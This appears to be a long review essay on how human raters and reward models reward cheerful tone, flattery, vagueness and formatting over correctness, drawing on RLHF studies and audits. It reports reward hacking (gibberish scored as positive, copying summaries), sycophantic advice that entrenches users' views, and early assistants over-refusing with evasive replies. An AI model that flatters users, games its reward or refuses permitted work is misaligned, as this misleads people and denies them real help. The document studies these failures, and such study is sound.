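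Rewarding sentiment in the user's messages is different from rewarding it in the model's replies. A user might write "great, thanks!" because the model correctly diagnosed her plant's problem, in which case the signal measures helpfulness. This experiment used idle chat, where a reply can hardly be right or wrong, so it could not separate gratitude for help from pleasure at being flattered.

### Happy stories from GPT-2

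In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages with positive sentiment. The model received a short passage and wrote the next 24 tokens. Labellers saw four continuations and picked the "most positive and happy" one. In a parallel task, they picked the most vividly descriptive one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained GPT-2 against it with a KL penalty.

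After training on about 5,000 choices, the model wrote continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. The constable smiles in all three of the trained model's sample continuations and in none of the original model's.

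Teaching tone took little data, even though the labels were noisy. Two labellers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that so little was needed because language models already learn a good deal about sentiment from ordinary text. If that is right, a reward model for an assistant probably learns which tone its raters prefer long before it learns to tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one.

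"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" also tested an automatic reward, the log odds from a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The log odds are the logarithm of P(positive) / P(negative). Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier's score 77% of the time. In a story about a local politician, one continuation from the second model ends "I love that story. You should read it again." This reads like the customer reviews the classifier was trained to score.

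Without the KL penalty, this model wrote the same gibberish after every opening, including the phrase "easily easily easily!", and the classifier rated it 99.97% positive. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty was therefore part of the task's definition, since the reward alone did little to encourage coherent text.

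Their other experiment, on summaries, went wrong for a reason unrelated to sentiment. After 60,000 human comparisons, the models had become what the researchers call "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% for the posts and 84% to 16% for the articles. One likely reason is that labellers can check for copying quickly, and copied text is usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, they found that the copying models had produced 26 accurate summaries of posts and 29 of articles, compared with 8 and 19 from a model that had learned by imitation. The copying had value, but the labellers favoured a quality that was easy to check over the one the researchers wanted, and tone is even easier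 to judge than copying.

A coding mistake flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy towards the text that labellers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural English. Because the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They later suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run.

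### The wedding parties

Another account of sentiment at OpenAI rests on much weaker evidence. Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors, told another researcher that staff had accidentally over-optimised a policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. The openings all came from a fiction dataset, and the policy steered every story to a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, though at least once the policy ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

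The other researcher posted this account from memory on an online forum. It is second-hand, not a published experiment, and it includes no samples of the stories, training curve or count of how many stories anyone checked.

A participant in the same forum discussion proposed the explanation that the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment and was probably far more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Even a small difference in the predicted probabilities could be enough to favor weddings, without weddings being any happier. Suppose the reward was a classifier's log odds, as in the Amazon experiment, and the classifier rated a reunion of old friends 99% likely to be positive and a wedding 99.9% (both figures are invented). The log odds are then 4.6 and 6.9. Under the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of a wedding over a reunion by e^(2.3/β),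 which is about 100 for β = 0.5 and about 10,000 for β = 0.25.

On this explanation, the reward also gave weddings high scores whatever the story was about, so the same ending could score well every time. A reward model for an assistant is trained on comparisons of answers to the same prompt. A wedding would presumably score badly as an answer to a question about yellow leaves, and no single reply can score well on every question. A cheerful tone can still score well across questions, because it fits almost any answer.

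### Evasive answers, 2022

A chatbot can become inoffensive and uninformative even when nobody has rewarded it for being pleasant. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early models that gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

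The cause was how Anthropic had collected its preference data, with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then marked the more harmful of two replies. These labels teach a reward model what to avoid, and the policy can avoid all of it by replying "I can't answer that". Refusing is also easier to learn than answering well, because the policy only has to recognise a risky prompt. The policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within their range. Anthropic's researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

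They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. But the harmlessness data still gave no guidance on what a really good reply to a harmful request looks like, such as one that explains the harm and tries to dissuade the user.

### What later work changed

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness in the earlier project, and they replaced the human labels for harmlessness. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies according to roughly ten written principles, then fine-tuned it on the rewrites. They trained the reward model on human labels for helpfulness and on a model's judgements of which of two replies better fitted a principle. They wanted an assistant that always engages with a request and gives its reasons when it declines.

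Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to those trained on human harmlessness labels. However, they were now instructed to choose the less evasive reply when two were equally harmless. This correction was sensible, but it means the result reflects a new standard of judgement as well as a new training method.

Researchers also returned to signals from users and began to measure their side effects. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had given to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would react to a reply, for instance with a long message or a joyful one. They then used these predictions to choose the best of 20 candidate replies, a method called best-of-n sampling. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with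 BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked both for unwanted behaviour.

| Reaction used to choose the reply | Wins minus losses against ordinary replies (percentage points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic and seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% | 3% |
| User replies at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
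| Positive message of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 3.5% |
| Joyful message of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 8% |

Selecting for long user messages won the most comparisons, but it also made unfriendly replies more common, perhaps because annoyed users write more. Selecting for joy came second and halved the share of controversial replies. On these figures, a sentiment signal was a better choice than one that only encouraged users to write more.

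Choosing replies for joy had its own drawback, since off-topic requests for information rose from 3% to 8%. Pang and colleagues also warn, though they did not test this, that a bot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger at an injustice. They did not measure how much information the replies contained, so their table would not show whether replies chosen for joy were less informative than the ones they replaced.

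The researchers only selected among finished replies and left reinforcement learning to later work, noting that a policy might learn to exploit the classifiers' mistakes. Companies have since trained chatbots on users' reactions at a far larger scale.

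## What raters, voters and users prefer

In 2022, OpenAI's instructions for the InstructGPT labellers defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task, for instance by using clear language and not rambling. In borderline cases, labellers had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. That same year, Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful. Tone could affect the ratings under both approaches, since people choosing between two assistants may well care how polite they are.

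The instructions don't determine how much tone counts in practice. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked crowdworkers to score 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. The models that wrote most of these texts are long out of date, but the result is about the raters, who may not have changed much.

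### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry score to each. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score(A) − score(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

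Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ estimates how much voters care about that feature. The first version covered length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, z is based on the difference in tokens divided by the total. That ratio is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520, so 20 extra tokens matter much less when both answers are long. The regression estimates the scores and the γs together. A model that wins mainly by writing long answers gets a lower score because the length term now explains many of its wins.

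In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. A language model sorted the answers by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. It was instructed to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was good or bad news.

| Tone of the answer | Wins against neutral answers | Coefficient, with length and formatting in the regression | Coefficient, without them |
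|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | +0.029 | +0.042 |
| Positive | 59% | +0.015 | +0.026 |
| Neutral | – | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | 36% | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | 54% | −0.003 | +0.001 |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a gap of 0.56 in Bradley–Terry scores, and beat negative ones 78% of the time. These raw win rates don't account for which model wrote an answer, how long it was or whether it was correct. LMArena had noticed that recent models were more emotionally expressive than older ones. If the recent models were also more capable, cheerful answers would win more often even if voters didn't care about tone.

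The regression coefficients are better evidence, because each model has its own score and the tone terms mostly reflect differences between battles involving the same models. They point the same way as the win rates for positive, neutral and negative answers, but they are small. The coefficient for length is 0.238, about eight times the one for very positive tone. Adding length and formatting to the regression also reduced the coefficient for very positive tone by about a third, so part of its apparent appeal came from answers that were longer or had more formatting. (The coefficients apply to rescaled features, so one can't compare them directly with the gap of 0.56.)

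Even small coefficients changed the ranking. When the regression controlled for tone, emojis, length and formatting together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for their expressive style, fell, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more soberly, rose.

Very negative answers may have succeeded partly because, as Arena suggests, they often responded to prompts such as "Roast me", where users want an insult. One of the site's examples points to another possible reason. A user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The classifier counts this reply as very negative, but it's correct, and a voter might well prefer it to a polite answer that invents a date.

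The example of a negative answer is both rude and wrong, so someone who voted against it could have been objecting to its tone or its accuracy. The reply criticises the user for including an unnecessary detail, then concludes that a girl whose three brothers each have two sisters has seven sisters, when she has one.

LMArena calls its analysis observational and acknowledges that positive tone may accompany quality. In a randomised trial, voters would see the same information in different tones. Li and colleagues hoped to run similar trials of length and formatting.

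### Why sentiment can seem irrelevant

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found almost no correlation between raters' preferences and an answer's sentiment (about 0.017) or its markers of politeness (−0.007). They used HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 project on helpful and harmless assistants.

A correlation this low is compatible with a clear preference for positive answers if few pairs differ in tone. Suppose that in 6% of pairs one answer is positive and the other neutral, and the positive one wins 64% of the time, as very positive answers did on Chatbot Arena. In the other 94% of pairs, both answers are positive in half and both are neutral in the rest. Positive answers then make up 50.8% of winners and 49.2% of losers, and the correlation between tone and winning is 0.06 × (0.64 − 0.36), or about 0.017.

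Oprea and Bâra's way of measuring sentiment probably hid some of the difference too. Each HH-RLHF pair consists of two copies of a dialogue that differ only in the last reply. The texts they measured average about 950 characters, and the winners are only 16 characters longer than the losers, which suggests that they scored whole dialogues. If so, most of the text in each pair was identical, so the two sentiment scores could hardly differ.

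Raters may also like a positive tone in harmless conversations but dislike it in conversations about something harmful. If so, the two effects partly cancel in the overall correlation. Many HH-RLHF conversations concern something harmful. In one, a user reports feeling much better when drunk. The rejected reply begins "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake", and the preferred one suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead of drinking.

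*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between measurable preferences, which are the differences between answers that a dataset contains, and expressed preferences, which are the differences that raters reward. If every pair in a dataset has two equally warm answers, the labels can't show whether raters like warmth.

To find the differences, they turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which that feature was strong. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.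 The researchers removed questions that have objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so their results mainly concern advice, opinions and casual conversation.

Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the seven datasets, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models that vary in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model, which was prompted for four answers with diverse values and wrote them in a fairly uniform style. A preference for warmth would therefore be much harder to detect in Community Alignment, even if its raters felt it just as strongly.

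Raters disagreed about tone where it varied. An informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations or emojis, made raters more likely to prefer an answer on Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it made them less likely to, and by more than any other feature that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets.

Some features directly contrast a pleasant manner with useful content. In the Reddit data, which come from votes on people's comments, offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance raised the win rate by 10 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, which was rated by Anthropic's crowdworkers, giving substantive advice instead of a brief, enthusiastic affirmation raised it by 6 points. Community Alignment's raters preferred practical steps to abstract advice about mindset (+17 points), but they also preferred optimistic answers that left out criticism (+12 points).

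The same analysis points to another explanation for some of LMArena's results. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request was associated with a 31-point lower win rate, the largest effect found there. LMArena's regression had no term for refusals, and a short refusal probably counts as neutral or slightly dismissive, so some of the apparent dislike of neutral and negative tones may be a dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues warn that their features, too, are only correlated with raters' choices and may not cause them.

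### Changing the manner of an answer

Hosking and colleagues deliberately varied the manner of models' answers to test whether it affects people's judgement. They told models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the answers and another marked errors, and neither group saw the instructions. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

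Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, more in assertive answers and fewer in hesitant ones. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the hesitant answers contained more.

Besides changing the tone, the hidden instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals when they compared error rates, but the remaining answers could still differ in content. Those differences alone would not explain why the crowdworkers' mistakes depended on how confident an answer sounded, because the researchers judged the same answers as the crowdworkers.

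This supports the suspicion that manner counts for more when content is hard to check. The crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), which anyone can spot. Assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though it isn't clear how much of this reflects a preference for confidence and how much reflects good answers sounding confident. The experiment did not vary warmth, which is different from confidence.

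A check within the same study suggests that asking raters about accuracy and manner separately only partly avoids the problem. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements, and the instructions asked crowdworkers to judge facts in absolute terms. Even so, crowdworkers marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. They may have assumed there were errors because the answers made a bad impression. If so, a pleasant tone could make a good impression and lead them to assume an answer has no errors.

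Separate ratings still give more information than a single vote. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* presents DIVERSE, an evaluation in which 21,352 people from the US and UK talked with pairs of models and compared them on five dimensions. Participants called ties much more often on trust, ethics and safety than on how well the models did the task. They often saw no difference in trustworthiness in an ordinary conversation, so an overall preference probably depended mostly on qualities where they could tell the models apart.

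DIVERSE recruited people from 22 demographic groups and weighted the results to match the census. Age was the main source of disagreement about which models were better. Chatbot Arena's votes come from whoever visits the site, so its estimates of how much people like a cheerful tone may not apply to the general public.

### Agreement and approval

Users often ask chatbots for advice about their own lives, where a pleasant answer may be one that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how people react to such answers. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but participants did not know this. Each participant read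 either a reply that affirmed the poster's actions or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns.

In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right, by about 62%, 43% and 25% respectively, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Because participants were randomly assigned their replies, the experiments show that the replies caused these differences, which neither Chatbot Arena's votes nor an existing preference dataset could establish.

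One of the experiments varied tone separately from agreement. Its 804 participants read a sycophantic or non-sycophantic reply in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, and the effect of agreement did not depend on style either. Penalising warmth in the reward signal would therefore leave much of the problem in place, since a model could still earn approval by agreeing with users in a neutral tone.

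Participants in the imagined conflicts each saw only one reply, so the experiments don't show how often people would choose the sycophantic reply if they saw both. Preference data usually record that kind of choice. In a side-by-side comparison, the critical reply might make people notice what the flattering one left out, or they might pick the one that took their side.

Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, though it can't show cause. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It looked for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort users' view of reality, lead them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or get them to act against their own values. For example, someone who describes a quarrel with a partner might come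 away certain that the partner is manipulative, though the chatbot has heard only one side.

Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users' short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests. Alternatively, people who want reassurance may rate a chatbot generously whatever it tells them, or those who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The study also measured the potential for harm, and a user at risk of a distorted belief may never form one.

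Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common in those about relationships and lifestyle. Anthropic emphasises that when people ask for help with emotions or major decisions, the chatbot's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases. However, the low rate applies to the model at the time of measurement and might not hold if a developer used approval ratings as a reward.

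## Tests of what trained reward models score highly

If raters slightly prefer cheerful answers, a reward model trained on their choices may have learned the same preference, exaggerated it or failed to learn it. Researchers can find out which happened by testing the reward model itself. This costs much less than surveying people, since a program can score thousands of texts.

### Labelling features and fitting a regression

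One kind of audit uses answers from an existing preference dataset. Researchers label each answer for features such as eloquence, score it with the reward model and regress the scores on those features, much as LMArena did with votes.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for a small reward model with 435 million parameters. The open-source project OpenAssistant had trained it partly on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 Turbo marked every dialogue in the dataset for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the data was supposed to teach. The other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, were features that a reward model might learn to reward by accident. The regression was

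score = constant for the pair + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + …,

where each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. The constant absorbs everything that the two answers in a pair share, such as the prompt, so a feature's β depends only on pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it.

Positive sentiment was among the five features that raised the reward model's score most, along with harmlessness, respect for privacy, helpfulness and eloquence. Harmlessness raised the score by 2.09 points, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. In an earlier version of the model, which had not been trained on HH-RLHF, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points.

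A regression can rank many features at once, using a large number of real answers (160,800 pairs here). But it can't separate a feature's effect from the effects of others that usually accompany it. If positive answers also tend to be more tactful, and no label covers tact, the regression attributes tact's effect to sentiment. The labels are also a language model's judgments, and Revel and colleagues found that some of them changed when a different model did the labelling. If the labelling model mistook warm answers for helpful ones, the regression would attribute part of tone's effect to helpfulness.

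In 26% of pairs, the reward model gave a higher score to the answer that raters had rejected, although it had trained on the same dataset. That is about how often the InstructGPT labellers disagreed with one another. Many of these pairs are also hard to judge, and GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of them. For pairs where the reward model contradicted the raters both before and after training on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters in only 34% of the cases where it preferred one answer. Much of the 26% may therefore come from doubtful labels, so the figure is poor evidence that the reward model favours cheerful text.

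To test tone more directly, the researchers had another language model rewrite about 1,600 pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. The researchers checked five features that the rewriting might have changed, and only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model switched to the rejected answer rose by a factor of 1.13 when the preferred answer became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected answer became more positive. (The paper's text has "chosen" in the second case, but the coefficient it cites is for rejected answers.) Both effects are small. Either one would raise a 10% chance of switching to about 11%.

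### Scoring every one-word answer

A regression can only test features that someone thought to label. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this limit by scoring every possible one-token answer. They took ten open reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and gave each the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model then scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

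An exhaustive search finds unexpected words with high scores. One model gave a very high score to "sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The models also differed a great deal, even when they came from the same developer. One such model ranked words like "love" and "wonder" near the top, while another ranked "freedom" first. An audit of a single reward model, such as OpenAssistant's, is therefore weak evidence about any other.

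Christian and colleagues then matched the tokens to lists of words that experts had graded by sentiment, one of them on a scale from −5 to 5. More positive words got higher scores. In eight of the ten models, one step up the scale also raised the score more among positive words than among negative ones.

But "love" is a sensible answer to a prompt asking for something great and "massacres" is not, so even a reward model with no bias toward cheerfulness would score positive words higher. When the researchers asked for the "worst thing ever" instead, negative words got the higher scores. With that prompt, the slope was on average steeper among negative words, though only half of the models showed this. The scores seem to depend mainly on whether a word suits the question.

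A fairer test of cheerfulness would use a factual question, such as "What is the capital of Peru?", and check whether "wonderful" scores higher than other wrong answers. Even then, the test would cover only single words, while an assistant's reply can contain both a diagnosis and a kind opening sentence.

A few words, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever. Neither tells the user anything, but a policy could give empty answers like these to a great many questions.

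### Comparing two versions of one answer

The most direct test uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. If a reward model consistently scores the friendlier version higher, friendliness is the likely reason. Such pairs are hard to make because a language model that makes an answer friendlier may also lengthen it, drop a caveat or correct a mistake.

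Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting each answer twice. GPT-4o first rewrote the answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so both versions had whatever general polish GPT-4o adds.

They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, and three chat models that they prompted to act as judges. They measured two things:

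- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. People did so about as often, and miscalibration was only about 15%, the lowest of the five. Judged against human preferences, the strong preference for lists is hardly an error, but this comparison can't detect a mistake that people and reward models share.

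The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people preferred it in 33.7%. The models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9%. The models and people disagreed on more than 50% of the jargon pairs (the miscalibration rate). Two judges choosing independently, at the same two rates as the models and people, would disagree about 49% of the time, so a reward model's choice on jargon was no guide to what people would choose.

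The sycophantic versions come closest to a cheerful tone. One of them tells the user, "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The reward models chose these versions no more often than people did, although they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of individual pairs. The chat models chose them about 75–85% of the time, and people about 50%. A developer who replaced human labels with a chat model's judgements could therefore reward flattery more than human raters would.

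Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found a similar division in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected answers that had a certain feature, removed it, and recorded how often each judge preferred the original. An indifferent judge would prefer the original 50% of the time. With 200 pairs per feature, results between about 43% and 57% could be due to chance.

| Judge | Lists | Exclamation marks | Affirmative tone |
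|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (prompted chat model) | 75.75% | 80.5% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic (writes out its verdict) | 88.75% | 77.75% | 85% |
| Pairwise model (compares two answers) | 93.5% | 64.25% | 47.75% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 68.5% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 50.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 84% | 38% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr (trained by direct preference optimisation) | 50% | 72% | 21% |

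GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. The three conventional reward models all scored answers lower for exclamation marks, and two of them also scored answers lower for an affirmative tone. These models are not fully independent, since OffsetBias is a retrained version of FsfairX. They are also now out of date, but they show that not every reward model favours cheerful wording.

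*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) added three kinds of emotional wording to good and bad answers, and most of the prompted judge models it tested did not favour the emotional versions. Emotional wording isn't always cheerful, so this finding only partly conflicts with the results for GPT-4 Turbo.

### Vague answers

Of the five features Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, vagueness is the closest to what makes a pleasant answer empty. They define it as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. A specific answer about the benefits of exercise explains that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one reads, "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." A vague reply about yellow leaves might mention water, light, nutrients, pests and general plant health without giving the user anything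 specific to check.

For the vague version, GPT-4o had to write something that sounded comprehensive but covered each point only briefly. For the specific version, it had to pick the point most relevant to the question and explain it in more depth, at about the same length. So a preference for longer answers should not explain the results.

The reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time, much more often than people did, and miscalibration was above 50%. The chat models also favored vague answers far more than people did. The researchers suggest that vague statements may receive fewer penalties in training data because they are harder to prove wrong.

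I am still cautious about the size of the effect. Most of the questions were about research on language processing and needed specialist knowledge, so the three human judges were the researchers themselves. They presumably knew which version was which, because they had defined the difference. Some questions also invite an overview, such as one about how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions, where a reader could reasonably want breadth.

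Formatting may also explain part of the reward models' preference for vague answers. In that example, the vague answer is a series of short labelled items, such as "Ongoing Challenges", while the specific one is continuous prose, and the same models scored structured answers higher in 89.5% of pairs. The experiment shows that a reward model can give a higher score to an answer with less content. It doesn't show whether a pleasant tone makes this more likely, because none of the vague answers was deliberately warm.

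Bharadwaj and colleagues found that some retraining helped. They took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and trained the reward models further on 1,000 of these pairs. They did the same for the other features, using 500 to 1,000 pairs for each.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
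| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the changes for length, sycophancy and structure could all be due to chance. The improvement on vagueness is large, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. However, GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both the retraining and the test, using the same instructions. The reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague. If so, the retraining would help less with a policy that is vague in some other way.

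### How the preferences get in

The training data already contain some of these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models. Raters had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained jargon.

Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify small irregularities in the data. This is plausible for features that people disliked and the models rewarded, but skew can also make a model appear to exaggerate a preference it has learned accurately. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 0.64 points. A reward model that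 added exactly 0.64 points to every structured answer would match the raters' preference perfectly. It would also score the structured version higher in every pair of otherwise identical answers. Its skew would therefore be 100%, because skew measures only which version scored higher, not by how much.

It is less clear why the reward models score vague answers highly. Vagueness had about the same correlation with human choices in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people chose vague answers much less often than the models did. The raters may therefore not have favoured vagueness as such. The models could have learned to reward it indirectly, perhaps through structure.

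A reward model can learn a surface preference from very few examples. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with a list from a dataset of preference pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51% of the time, so it was nearly indifferent. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without one.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for lists |
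|---|---|
| 0% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74% |
| 0.7% | 77.5% |
| 1.4% | 79.5% |

The full dataset had at most about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is no more than about 100. Those first hundred pairs produced most of the effect. For bold text, 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

The added pairs showed a preference for lists unusually clearly, since the two answers differed only in the list and nothing else in the data favored the answer without one. In an ordinary dataset, a few hundred such pairs might matter less, but ordinary data can contain many more of them. Without the filtering, a reward model trained on data from the same source preferred lists 92.5% of the time. A few hundred labels from raters who like exclamation marks might affect tone similarly, though Zhang and colleagues tested only lists and bold text.

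### Setting style against correctness

A reward model's bias toward a surface feature does most harm when it leads the model to score a wrong answer above a correct one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this. For each of 1,327 prompts, it has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of these, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in three, and the incorrect answer does in the other three.

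In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01 points. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. Best-of-n sampling would have picked this longer, wrong answer from the three.

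RM-Bench tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. One of the best scored the correct answer above the incorrect one in 70.1% of comparisons overall. When the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, the accuracy of leading models fell to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Style here means length and formatting, so RM-Bench does not test tone.

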